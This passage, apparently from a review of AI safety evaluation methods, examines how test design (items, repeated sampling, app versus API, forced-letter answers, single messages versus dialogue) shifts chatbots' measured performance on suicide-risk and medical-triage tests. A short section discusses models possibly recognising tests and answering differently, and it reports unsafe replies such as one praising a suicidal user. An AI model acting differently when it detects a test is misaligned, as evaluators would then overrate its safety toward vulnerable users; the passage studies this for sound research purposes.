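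Another choice is how openly the items express suicidal thoughts. Peart and colleagues, citing Li and colleagues, report that DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts and 51.9% of implicit ones. The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, from February 2025, contains neither result. It tested only implicit messages, and 60.8% of DeepSeek-R1's replies were suitable. The figure 96.13 appears beside the model's name, but it measures how similar the model's replies were under two different system prompts. Both results probably come from the version Li and colleagues published in November 2025, but they have not been confirmed there, so the size of the gap is known only second-hand.

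The first version shows how difficult implicit messages can be, but not whether the models recognised the danger. The researchers had a language model write messages combining situations such as debt or bereavement with patterns of thinking associated with suicide, and kept those in which two annotators both saw suicidal thoughts. In one message, a person watches an excited child in a queue and later describes wanting to fade out like the end of a film. A suitable reply had to encourage the person to seek support. GPT-4 judged the replies, and its prompt stated that the writer had suicidal tendencies, whereas the tested models saw only the message. A reply could fail because the model missed the hint, or because it responded to the sadness without recommending help. In one unsuitable reply, the model praised the user for finding comfort in the idea of an end.

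### Samples, versions, prompts and products

A language model can give different replies to the same message, because it usually picks each word partly at random. McBain and colleagues found strong agreement between repeated runs for Claude and GPT-4o, but Gemini's runs had a correlation of 0.73, well below the correlation of 0.92 between human respondents' two sittings. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled each answer 20 times, and the models usually chose the same action in more than 90% of the samples, even where people were evenly divided. Repeated runs of one model therefore can't represent a group of people with different views.

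Cantor and colleagues put 30 questions to five models, each reached in two ways, and repeated each of the 300 combinations 100 times. In 266 combinations, the model answered directly at most 10% or at least 90% of the time, so one or two attempts would usually have shown its typical behaviour. Models were less predictable on high-risk questions, where 16 of the 50 combinations fell between those limits. In one such question, a user who felt they had exhausted every option asked whether suicide may be justified. Through the interface, GPT-5.3 answered it directly 43 times out of 100, so a single attempt would more often than not have recorded a nondirect reply.

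New versions can change how products rank against each other as well as how often they fail. Between late 2024 and March 2026, direct answers to high-risk questions fell from 78% to 41% in the ChatGPT app and from 69% to 61% in Claude's, but rose from 20% to 85% in Gemini's, reversing the order of the three. The comparison is approximate because two researchers coded the earlier replies and a language model classified the later ones, though the classifier agreed with human coders on 96.3% of a sample.

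Even when the model version is fixed, the system prompt can change the ranking. Li and colleagues tested eight models with a plain prompt and with one that mentioned the user's "existential concerns" and asked the model to respond carefully. With the second prompt, DeepSeek-R1's share of suitable replies fell from 60.8% to 34.3%, and the model dropped from third place to seventh, while GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. But the share of very poor replies, those scoring below 60 out of 100, fell for seven of the eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, so whether the second prompt improved that model's replies depends on the measure.

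The largest differences were between products. Cantor and colleagues sent every question both through the companies' public apps and through programming interfaces, where they added no system prompt. The table gives the share of direct answers, calculated from their results for individual questions.

| Model | Very-high-risk questions, interface | Very-high-risk questions, app | High-risk questions, interface | High-risk questions, app |
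|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 95% | 61% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43% | 2.7% | 99% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 14% | 65% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 0.2% | 80% | 38% |

On the very-high-risk questions, Claude gave the most direct answers through the interface and none in the app. Switching the test from the interface to the app would therefore have changed its rank from the least cautious of the five models to the most cautious. But ChatGPT answered more very-high-risk questions directly in the app than through the interface, and Gemini did the same with high-risk questions. Subtracting the same amount from every model's interface score would therefore not predict how the apps behave.

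Direct answers are only a rough measure of safety. When a user wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly in all 100 attempts through the interface and in none through the app. Answering directly may well be better for the user in this case. Cantor and colleagues also did not grade how dangerous the answers to the riskier questions were, and about two thirds of the direct answers to those questions included a referral to a crisis service or mental health professional.

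The comparison doesn't show which part of an app makes the difference. Companies may add a system prompt, filters, memory or ready-made crisis messages. Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their chat apps, while OpenAI and Meta do not. Interface tests still matter because other developers build products on the same models. Cantor and colleagues describe a child who mentions suicidal thoughts to a character in a video game whose developer added no crisis safeguards. They expect products with their own system prompts to fall somewhere between the interface and the app, but they did not test any.

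### Familiar items and recognisable tests

A language model's training text may include published tests along with their scoring keys. This is harder to check than whether volunteers at a crisis centre have seen a test before, because the centre can ask them. The SIRI's items and the expert ratings for the SIRI-2 may have spread through theses and teaching material over the decades. McBain and colleagues do not mention this among their study's limitations.

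The scores are some evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had learned the experts' average ratings could have scored close to 12.9, but the best total was 36.7. A model may still have learned which replies crisis trainers recommend, as a human trainee does. This would be harmless, or even welcome, if the knowledge also improved its replies to real people. But if it only helped with familiar wording, the score would overstate how well the model handles new remarks.

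The 30 questions may also be in newer models' training data, since the first study appeared in 2025, before Cantor and colleagues ran theirs. But in the later study, the ChatGPT and Gemini apps directly answered some very-high-risk questions that no chatbot had answered directly in 2024, which doesn't look like the result of training to pass the set. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by creating new messages, although a language model wrote them and some drew on real Reddit posts. Researchers could check for the problem directly by rebuilding the test, as they did with ImageNet. For the SIRI-2, they would write new remarks and replies, have experts rate them, and give models both versions. None of the studies of suicide-related items described here did this.

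A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, and the SIRI-2 is easy to recognise from its format. Human respondents also know they are being tested and may try to make a good impression, but a crisis centre can later observe them on calls. If a model is more careful with text that looks like a test, its score will overstate how well it responds to users. The score could also understate this, since a model that treats a question as an exercise may answer more freely than it would answer a person in danger.

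Cantor and colleagues ran each attempt in a separate browser session and switched off memory where they could, partly so that the companies' systems would not notice one user repeatedly asking about suicide. They also compared the automated attempts with 330 responses collected by hand, and the two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.985. But a model could still recognize a test from the wording of the questions, and the agreement does not rule this out because the attempts by hand were tests too. To measure the effect of recognizing a test, researchers would need to present the same remark once in an obvious test and once in what looks like an ordinary chat. Any lead-up that made the chat convincing would also give the model more information about the user, so the obvious test would have to include the same information.

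## How the answer format changes measured triage

The required answer format can change a model's test result even when the case stays the same. A dispute about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how large this effect can be. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then gave the same emergencies to six other models, which under-triaged between 17% and 50%, depending on the wording of the case and the answer format.

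### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions. One contains only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other adds measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians independently assigned each of the 60 cases to a level of care and agreed closely (kappa of 0.90). Level A means monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. For half of the cases, the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels.

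The team also varied the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Combining these gave 16 variants of each case, or 960 messages, each sent in a new conversation. Every message ended with the same instructions, which required ChatGPT Health to write an explanation of up to 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to rely only on the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

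The 52% under-triage rate refers to 33 of 64 responses. The 64 responses come from four cases, two versions each of an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). In all 33 errors, 28 of them on asthma, ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D. The team later tested four more familiar emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions, and ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the rate from 52% to 17%, so it depends heavily on which emergencies the test includes.

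In cases with two acceptable triage levels, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation more often when family or friends played down the symptoms. Its answer differed from the one it gave to the basic version in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without. The odds of a change in a given case were almost 12 times as high with the remark, but this estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw totals give an odds ratio of only about 4.5 because they ignore differences between cases.

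Most of these changes were less serious than readers might infer from the odds ratio. Only 21 of the 40 changed recommendations were for less urgent care, and only three of the 480 responses to these cases fell below the acceptable range. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect on under-triage in cases with a single right answer. But reassurance may affect other models more. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, it recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a reassuring remark but in only one of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. Both studies put the reassurance in a single message, so neither measured the effect of repeating it over several turns.

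ChatGPT Health can also show a banner with a link to a suicide and crisis lifeline. The team tested this with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again in two versions and 16 variants. In one scenario, where the person had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the symptoms-only version and in none of the 16 after the team added laboratory results and vital signs. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, quotes a senior researcher describing the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk".

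The results are stronger evidence that the banner is inconsistent than that it is inverted. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the person had identified a method, all from one scenario, and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they had not, 23 of them from another scenario. A test that recorded only the letter would have missed the problem, since the banner appears separately from the model's answer.

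### The objection to forced letters

According to the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, one reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and then matching its answers to the four levels, because it might hedge more when it did not have to pick a letter. The researchers kept the format, replying that it made scoring reproducible and left less room for interpretation. They acknowledged that they had not tested other prompts, and they added the forced choice of a letter to the study's limitations.

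Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that error rates in real use would probably be at least as high as theirs, because their test cases were complete and well organised, while real users often leave things out. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026), objected that the study did not reflect typical use. Neither claim can be checked from the original data, which contain only one answer format and no real conversations.

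### Two studies with opposite results

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested general-purpose models through APIs because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region. Their results are therefore more direct evidence about the test than about ChatGPT Health.

In Study 1, five models answered 17 new scenarios written by language models under a physician's direction. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models answered ordinary patient messages. The largest difference came from an asthma case that each model answered 25 times in each format. When they could answer in their own words, all five models recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 still did so every time, but GPT-5.2 did so only 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never.

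The researchers also tested other parts of the instructions separately, such as the ban on clarifying questions and the 150-word limit, and none had an effect of comparable size. The wording of the case did matter in another part of Study 1. When Claude Opus had to choose a letter for a realistic patient message about asthma, it did not recommend emergency care in any of five attempts. For a shorter message about the same case, it recommended emergency care in all five. So a model that seems unaffected by the answer format in one test can still fail when the wording changes.

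An earlier version of the paper reported only Study 1, and its title said that evaluation format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. The evidence was weaker than that claim because Study 1 did not use Ramaswamy and colleagues' own scenarios, and it sent the ordinary patient messages without the system prompt or the answer instructions. Removing either one could have affected accuracy.

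Study 2 used the basic variant of all 60 original cases. In this variant, the patient is a white man with no reassuring relatives and no trouble getting care. A language model rewrote each case in the words a patient might use, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or apparent urgency. Six models answered both versions of each case, with and without being required to choose a letter. Two language models assigned a letter to each free-text answer. The table gives the share of answers within the range that the original physicians accepted.

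| Wording of the case | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's words | 84.4% | 78.7% |

With the original wording, removing the answer instructions barely changed overall accuracy. With the patient's words, free-text answers scored 5.7 points lower than forced-letter answers, the reverse of what Study 1 had suggested. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew the general claim that natural interaction restores performance and changed "not" to "not only" in the title.

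The gap between free-text and multiple-choice scores also varied by model. On prompts in the patient's words, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 86.7% when it had to choose a letter and 74.2% in free text, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.0% and 81.7%. Claude Opus scored highest of the six models on the exact original prompt, but second lowest when it answered prompts in the patient's words in free text. With only 60 cases, differences of a few points between models may be due to chance. Still, as with apps and programming interfaces, no fixed correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

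A different instruction can have an even larger effect. In a small extension, the researchers asked models to act as an experienced frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how urgently the patient needs care. The models still had to choose one of four levels. GPT-5.3 Instant rose to 90.0%, the highest score in either study, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 66.7%. Each model answered each case only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

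Study 2 only partly supports the argument that the original error rates were a lower bound. Informal wording did not make the models less accurate when they had to choose a letter. Missing measurements were a bigger problem. The models' free-text accuracy was 84.7% on cases with measurements and 72.6% on those with only symptoms and history, and the original prompt produced a similar gap. Real users may well get worse advice because they leave out important facts, but the results give little reason to expect this from informal writing alone.

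### The four emergency cases

In Study 2, the differences were much larger in the emergencies than in average accuracy. The next table shows how often ChatGPT Health and the six models recommended the emergency department in the four cases the 52% figure is based on. It gives both counts where the two judges disagreed about the free-text answers.

| Case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free text | Six models, patient's words, forced letter |
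|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The six models' under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt. When they responded to the patient's words, it was 50% if they answered freely and 21% if they answered with a letter. Removing only the answer instructions from the original prompt raised under-triage from 17% to 35% but barely changed overall accuracy across the 60 cases.

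Every answer that the judges placed below D received a C, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe these answers as same-day recommendations, so the 50% does not mean that the models told half of these patients to wait a day or two. For symptoms-only ketoacidosis, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. For symptoms-only asthma, they recommended care within hours at an urgent care centre or emergency department. The scale has no letter for "today", so a judge must choose between C, which allows a wait of up to 48 hours, and D, which sends the patient to the emergency department now.

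The judges' choice of C may have been reasonable. A physician who did not know the judges' decisions reviewed 24 free-text answers, which the researchers had chosen to include many difficult ones. Two were answers to the symptoms-only emergencies, and the physician thought that both recommended C, that C was appropriate, and that the advice was safe. The physician reviewed 15 answers again because of disagreements, and chose a level of care within the benchmark's accepted range for only six of them. This was one physician and a difficult sample, whereas three physicians had set the original standard and agreed closely. But the result suggests that some apparent errors depend on which physicians set the standard.

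The standard is easiest to question when the case omits the measurements. Ramaswamy and colleagues classed the asthma attack as an emergency partly because raised carbon dioxide in the blood and a weak peak flow, a measure of how fast the patient can breathe out, were signs of impending respiratory failure. The symptoms-only version leaves out both measurements but keeps D as the only correct answer. Similarly, in the ketoacidosis case, a person who already knows they have type 1 diabetes would usually have a glucose meter, so asking for a reading is a natural response.

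These objections do not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. The asthma case with measurements included the signs of respiratory failure, but ChatGPT Health still chose C in 13 of 16 variants, including the basic one. The six models chose D in all 12 of their responses to the basic variant, with the same prompt and a forced letter. Neither the answer format nor the reassuring remarks and other variations can explain this difference, so it must come from something else, such as the underlying model or the way OpenAI configured the product.

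ChatGPT Health's explanations are further evidence that requiring a letter did not simply override good advice. In one response to the asthma case, it wrote that the patient could still speak in full sentences and did not appear to be in immediate danger, but needed prompt evaluation. This fits C better than D, though "prompt" could also mean the same day. In one ketoacidosis response, it advised the patient to "seek emergency care sooner if you develop persistent vomiting", so the model can give conditional advice even when it must also choose a letter.

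Comparing ChatGPT Health with the six models requires some caution because its 52% covers all 16 variants. On the basic variants alone, it under-triaged one case of four, or 25%. It recommended emergency care for symptoms-only asthma in only one of 16 attempts, which happened to be the basic variant. Four responses are too few to show whether the product was better or worse than the other models overall.

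### Different advice or different scoring

When a model answers C in free text and D with a letter, the format may have changed its recommendation. D may be the safer choice when the model can't ask for a glucose reading or explain when to go to the emergency department. Alternatively, the model may have meant much the same thing both times, and the judge may have lost some of that meaning when it reduced the prose to a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected separate answers for each format, so they cannot fully distinguish between these explanations. Their two letter formats also differed, because the original prompt asks for an explanation with the letter and the version in the patient's words forbids one.

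In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the effect inside three smaller models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The models were Qwen3-8B and two versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). They used an earlier set of rewrites of the same 60 cases.

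Answering in free text instead of by letter raised the smaller Gemma model's score from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered the larger one's from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen also did slightly worse in free text, but the difference could be chance. In most of the cases that the smaller Gemma got right only in free text, it had chosen the letter B when the correct answer was C. When the researchers tested the four options in every possible order, its accuracy with letters rose to 69.8%. The original order had therefore lowered its score considerably, although the model didn't simply favour the letter B.

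The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise emergencies from the models' internal activity, to test whether the models retained information about urgency. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored between 0.95 and 1.00 with either answer format on activity from when the models were processing the case description. It scored lower on activity from just before the models answered, and for Qwen it did no better than guessing.

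Fraile Navarro and colleagues also identified internal features that respond to medical text. These features were active while the models processed the case but inactive just before they produced an answer letter, when most of the strongest activity related to the answer instructions. The researchers conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect appear when the model selects an answer rather than when it processes the case.

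Part of this result was unavoidable because the answer instructions came after the case. These models process text from left to right, so the instructions could not have changed how they processed the case itself. The information about urgency weakened about as much before free-text answers as before letter answers, so that weakening alone cannot explain why the answers differ. When the researchers altered the features they had linked to the answer format in the smaller Gemma, at most two of its 60 answers changed. The internal evidence is therefore consistent with the format affecting how a model turns its understanding into an answer, but it doesn't establish a cause.

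### Advice that depends on the next message

A model that answers in free text doesn't have to choose a letter, but a one-turn test still has to score its reply before the conversation is over. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the 720 free-text answers to the patient's words made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. In 37%, the model asked the patient at least one direct question. These figures are approximate because the researchers used keyword searches rather than having people read every answer. The share of answers with a direct question ranged from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash.

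In the smaller open models, by contrast, answers that deferred the decision explain little of the format effect. When the follow-up by Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the judges an extra category for such answers, both judges used it for only four of the larger Gemma's 60 answers, two of Qwen's and none of the smaller Gemma's.

An extra category also doesn't settle how to score conditional advice from larger models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, separately counts responses with no explicit recommendation, which were 1.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's responses and 4.0% of Grok 4.1's. But a reply such as "see someone today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse" does contain a recommendation, so the grader still has to decide how urgent it is.

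The different scores don't measure how a patient might act on the answer. In the symptoms-only asthma case, the patient has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times, with only partial relief. If the model answers C, the grader records under-triage. A patient who reads what C stands for learns that they should see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and might wait until the day after tomorrow.

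The model might instead answer in prose, as in this invented example based on the replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe: "Get seen today, within the next few hours, at an urgent care centre or an emergency department. If the tightness returns within four hours of using your inhaler, go to the emergency department immediately." A judge who scores only the main recommendation may also give this a C, even though the advice is much more urgent than before and includes a warning sign to watch for.

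If the same reply is the first turn of a dialogue, the outcome is still open. An hour later, the patient may write that the tightness has returned. The model has already said what to do if this happens, so it should now send them to the emergency department. That would be the right care, but an hour later than the benchmark requires. If it instead suggests another dose of the inhaler and a good night's sleep, it has failed when the patient most needed the right advice. The patient might also never write back, so the first message has to be clear enough for them to act on without further help.

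Suppose that 100 people receive this first reply and that the tightness returns for 40 of them. Thirty of the 40 write back. Of the ten who don't, five remember the instruction and go to the emergency department. If the model sends 27 of the 30 there and they follow its advice, 32 of the 40 get emergency care. If it sends only six, the total falls to 11. A one-turn test that scores the first reply as C would record 100 under-triaged patients in both cases.

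Conditional advice may still be unsafe because it relies on patients to notice when they are getting worse and to act in time. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues criticised ChatGPT Health for apparently waiting until the asthma attack became undeniable instead of recognising where it was heading. They consider it a mistake to advise waiting for a warning sign when the existing signs already call for emergency care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think that when the model lacks important measurements, it can be defensible to first recommend same-day care and state clearly which changes would require emergency care. Continuing the conversation would show whether a model follows up correctly, but physicians would still need to decide how much delay is acceptable.

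The dispute gives good reason to doubt that a forced-choice score predicts behavior in free conversation unless a matched free-text test confirms it. Changing the format sometimes raised the measured failure rate and sometimes lowered it, by different amounts for different models, so it can distort forecasts of both a model's failure rate and its rank. Results for some cases were more stable. All six models recommended the emergency department for the ketoacidosis patient with laboratory results in every format, and most failed to recommend it for the asthma patient described only by symptoms, regardless of format.

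Neither team tested an escalating dialogue. Ramaswamy and colleagues started a new conversation for every message, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues scored only the first reply. Fraile Navarro's team calls for tests with scripted patient answers, so that a model can ask questions before it makes its final recommendation. They consider this the most important experiment missing from research on AI triage, including their own. Such a test could show whether a model uses the glucose reading it asked for. Measuring behaviour under escalation would also require a script in which the patient gets worse or resists the advice.

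## The same facts in one message or spread over a conversation

In the conversation about the lease, the person let slip one fact at a time. A test writer could put the same facts into a single message: "I've been awake since three, I'm giving up my flat, I need someone to take my cat, and I've stopped putting anything in the calendar." The signs of risk are the same, but the assistant no longer has to pick them out from requests for help with letters. In another version, the person mentions only the lease at first, and brings up the lost sleep and the cat only if the assistant asks how they are or why they are moving.

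When all the facts are in one message, the model has to judge how serious they are together. When they are spread over a conversation, it also has to connect them, for example a remark at turn 12 with one at turn 4, and bring up a subject the user hasn't mentioned. If the user reveals facts only when asked, the model has to think of the questions. A test that puts everything in one message can't detect a failure to connect the facts or ask for them, so its score predicts behavior in dialogue only if such failures are rare.

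People often hold facts back. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations with British general practitioners in which only four patients raised everything they wanted to discuss. In interviews with 21 women who had experienced domestic abuse, some said they told a friend or relative only after that person noticed something was wrong and asked. People may be more open with a machine. In one experiment, participants reported less fear of disclosing things to a virtual interviewer when they believed it was fully automated.

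### Facts that come only if the model asks

Medical exam questions usually contain every fact needed for the answer, but a doctor has to find those facts. To measure the difference, *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* (Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 608 diagnosis questions from a neurosurgery question bank into interviews. One copy of GPT-4o played the doctor and another played the patient. In some interviews, a third copy supplied examination findings, laboratory results and scans when the doctor asked for them.

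The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the 218 questions that did not depend on an image. The model attempted each question five times in each format.

| How the facts arrived | With answer options | Without answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Whole case in one text | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| Interview with the patient only | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Interview with the patient, clinical data on request | 67.4% | 61.8% |

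Only part of the fall from 78.4% to 30.3% comes from the model having to ask for the facts, because patients can't normally report their own reflexes or scan results. About 73% of these questions contained such findings, but in the patient-only interviews the model playing the doctor asked for them in only about a third of cases. Once it could request clinical data, its accuracy without answer options rose to 61.8%, about 17 points below its score on the written case.

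In the patient-only interviews, GPT-4o was right twice as often when it could choose the diagnosis from a list, probably because the list gave it diagnoses that had not come up in the interview. A multiple-choice test can therefore overestimate how well a model gathers facts, even when the test requires the model to gather them itself.

In one case, the patient had a brainstem stroke, and the question was which artery was responsible. Only the patient could supply the decisive fact, that a chiropractor had recently manipulated their neck, which pointed to a tear in the vertebral artery. GPT-4o and human doctors who relied mainly on the clinical data often named the wrong artery, and those who skipped the patient interview consistently got it wrong.

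Some of the lost accuracy comes from converting exam questions into interviews rather than from the model, because the simulated patient can only give information that the exam question included. In a case of spinal infection, for example, the doctors often asked sensible questions about diabetes and drug use, but the patient replied, "I don't know," because the exam question mentioned neither.

In interviews without answer options, ten neurosurgery residents were correct 70.0% of the time, compared with 28.3% for GPT-4o. But the comparison used only eight cases, and the residents did not answer the same cases in written form, so we can't tell whether their accuracy also falls when they have to ask for the facts. GPT-4o was also given the task of finding a diagnosis. An assistant asked for a shorter letter has no such task, and must first decide whether it needs to ask a question.

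### Five messages about suicide in three formats

In the interviews, the model could miss a fact by failing to ask about it. A script prevents this because the user discloses the same facts whatever the model replies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 scripts of five user messages each for *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*. In eight scripts, the user's general distress grows into acute suicide risk. In four of these, the user states the risk increasingly openly, and in the other four, the user conveys it through hints, farewells or denials that don't fit the circumstances. The remaining four scripts are controls, in which the user is severely distressed but not suicidal.

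Three experts decided before the test how urgent a reply each message required and by which turn a model had to direct the person to real-world help. The researchers then gave the scripts to the consumer versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Gemini (3.5 Flash) and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, in three formats:

- *Isolated messages*: each message went into a new conversation on its own.
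- *Reconstructed prompts*: each message went into a new conversation together with all the earlier user messages, but without any replies.
- *Real dialogue*: all five messages went into one conversation, and the system replied to each in turn.

Two raters scored the replies without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements. The next table shows how many series, out of 24 per format (eight scripts for each of three systems), included a timely and appropriate intervention. An intervention counted if it came by the experts' deadline, was urgent enough and contained no major safety error.

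| Format | By turn 3 | By turn 4 | By turn 5 | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated messages | 1 | 9 | 15 | 10 (41.7%) |
| Reconstructed prompts | 11 | 21 | 21 | 21 (87.5%) |
| Real dialogue | 1 | 10 | 13 | 12 (50.0%) |

Isolated messages and reconstructed prompts are both single-turn tests, but they would lead to very different forecasts. Someone who tested only reconstructed prompts would expect timely help in seven out of eight dialogues, when it actually came in half of them. The isolated messages gave a much closer estimate of the average, but possibly for the wrong reason. Systems that received isolated messages lacked the earlier facts, while systems in dialogue had them and still intervened at about the same rate. Systems intervened appropriately in 15 of 24 cases when they received the acute fifth message alone, and in 13 when it came at the end of the dialogue. The difference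 may be due to chance, but the four earlier messages of growing distress did not visibly increase appropriate interventions.

All three systems received the same eight scripts, so the 24 series are not independent tests. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the formats script by script. The systems did worse in real dialogue than with reconstructed prompts on seven scripts and equally well on the eighth. If the format made no difference, all seven differences would point the same way with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. The direction of the average effect is fairly secure for these scripts and systems, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 50 percentage points.

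It is harder to say what caused the 37.5-point gap, because the reconstructed prompts differed from the real dialogue in several ways, any or all of which could have contributed. The prompts opened with an instruction that told the system that the statements came from the same user, and asked it to respond to the latest one "while considering all information provided". The real dialogue had no such instruction. It tells the system to combine the facts, which is much of what the test is supposed to measure, and hints that the earlier statements matter. A person in distress is unlikely to add such a line. The reconstructed prompts also placed the facts side by side and left out the system's own earlier replies, which can affect later ones.

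A fairer comparison would test both the real dialogue and the reconstructed prompts with and without the instruction, giving four combinations instead of two. If adding the instruction improved results in the dialogue as much as removing it worsened them for the prompts, the instruction would explain most of the gap. Liu and colleagues call for this type of experiment and do not claim to have isolated a cause.

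The effect also varied widely between systems. ChatGPT gave timely help in one more script in dialogue than with reconstructed prompts, Gemini in three fewer, and Doubao in seven fewer. Each system was tested on eight scripts, so Doubao must have helped in time in at least seven of the reconstructed prompts and at most one of the dialogues. Gemini's difference could be due to chance. Reconstructed prompts therefore predicted ChatGPT's average performance in these dialogues reasonably well but were almost useless for predicting Doubao's.

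Reconstructed prompts, the format with the most timely interventions, also produced the most false alarms on the control scripts. Across 60 replies per format, the systems wrongly identified suicide risk in 7 replies to isolated messages (11.7%), 13 to reconstructed prompts (21.7%) and 11 to dialogue turns (18.3%). They recommended emergency help unnecessarily in 3, 7 and 6 replies, respectively. These differences are uncertain because there were only four control scripts.

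Several details limit how far the results apply. Liu and colleagues repeated only two of the scripts, and the first appropriate intervention came at the same turn in 14 of 18 repeated series, so some of the 24 outcomes in each format could change on another attempt. They also report setting the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, as low as it would go and adding a short system instruction. Public chat apps don't usually offer these settings, so the tested systems may differ slightly from what users get. The raters did not count crisis notices that the platforms displayed outside the replies.

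### A suicidal statement late in a transcript

A long conversation can also make a clear statement harder to recognise, even when the person says everything relevant at once. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested this with 400 statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts. They inserted the statements after 0 to 200 speaker turns in eight transcripts, five from psychotherapy and three synthetic. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians made the same yes-or-no judgement about suicidal thoughts.

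The researchers measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of suicidal statements detected) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Someone who scores 86% on both has an F1 of 0.86. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both with no preceding turns and with 200. F1 fell in every model family as the number of preceding turns grew. Larger and newer models scored higher, but their scores also fell.

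Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns, so a drop in accuracy between the two formats doesn't by itself show that a model is unsafe. The task was easier in one respect than an assistant's usual situation, because the models were told to look for suicidal thoughts and didn't have to notice the risk while doing something else. They also didn't have to write a reply to the person.

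When the researchers extended the test to 1,500 turns for 12 of the best models, the decline depended on the content of the preceding conversation, not just on its length, and adversarial material caused the largest drop. Restating the instructions raised the median F1 on therapy transcripts by 0.12 and recovered about 89% of the loss, so the models could evidently still recognise the statements. This result also makes it more plausible that Liu and colleagues' reconstructed prompts did better partly because of their added instruction, although that instruction told the model to combine the user's remarks rather than reminding it of its task.

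Further disclosure can also improve models' replies. Peart and colleagues cite *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), in which models became more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after several disclosures. But 14% of the replies still encouraged the user to keep talking to the model.

### Five remarks in an everyday chat

Peart and colleagues better isolated the effect of spreading facts over a conversation by keeping the rest of the conversation the same. A young person asks an assistant for help with a reply to a friend, a caption for holiday photos, a meal from pasta and an egg, a monthly budget and finally a weekend away. The user sends the same messages in the same order whatever the model replies. Some versions include five remarks that suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse at low, medium or high strength, making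 nine scenarios.

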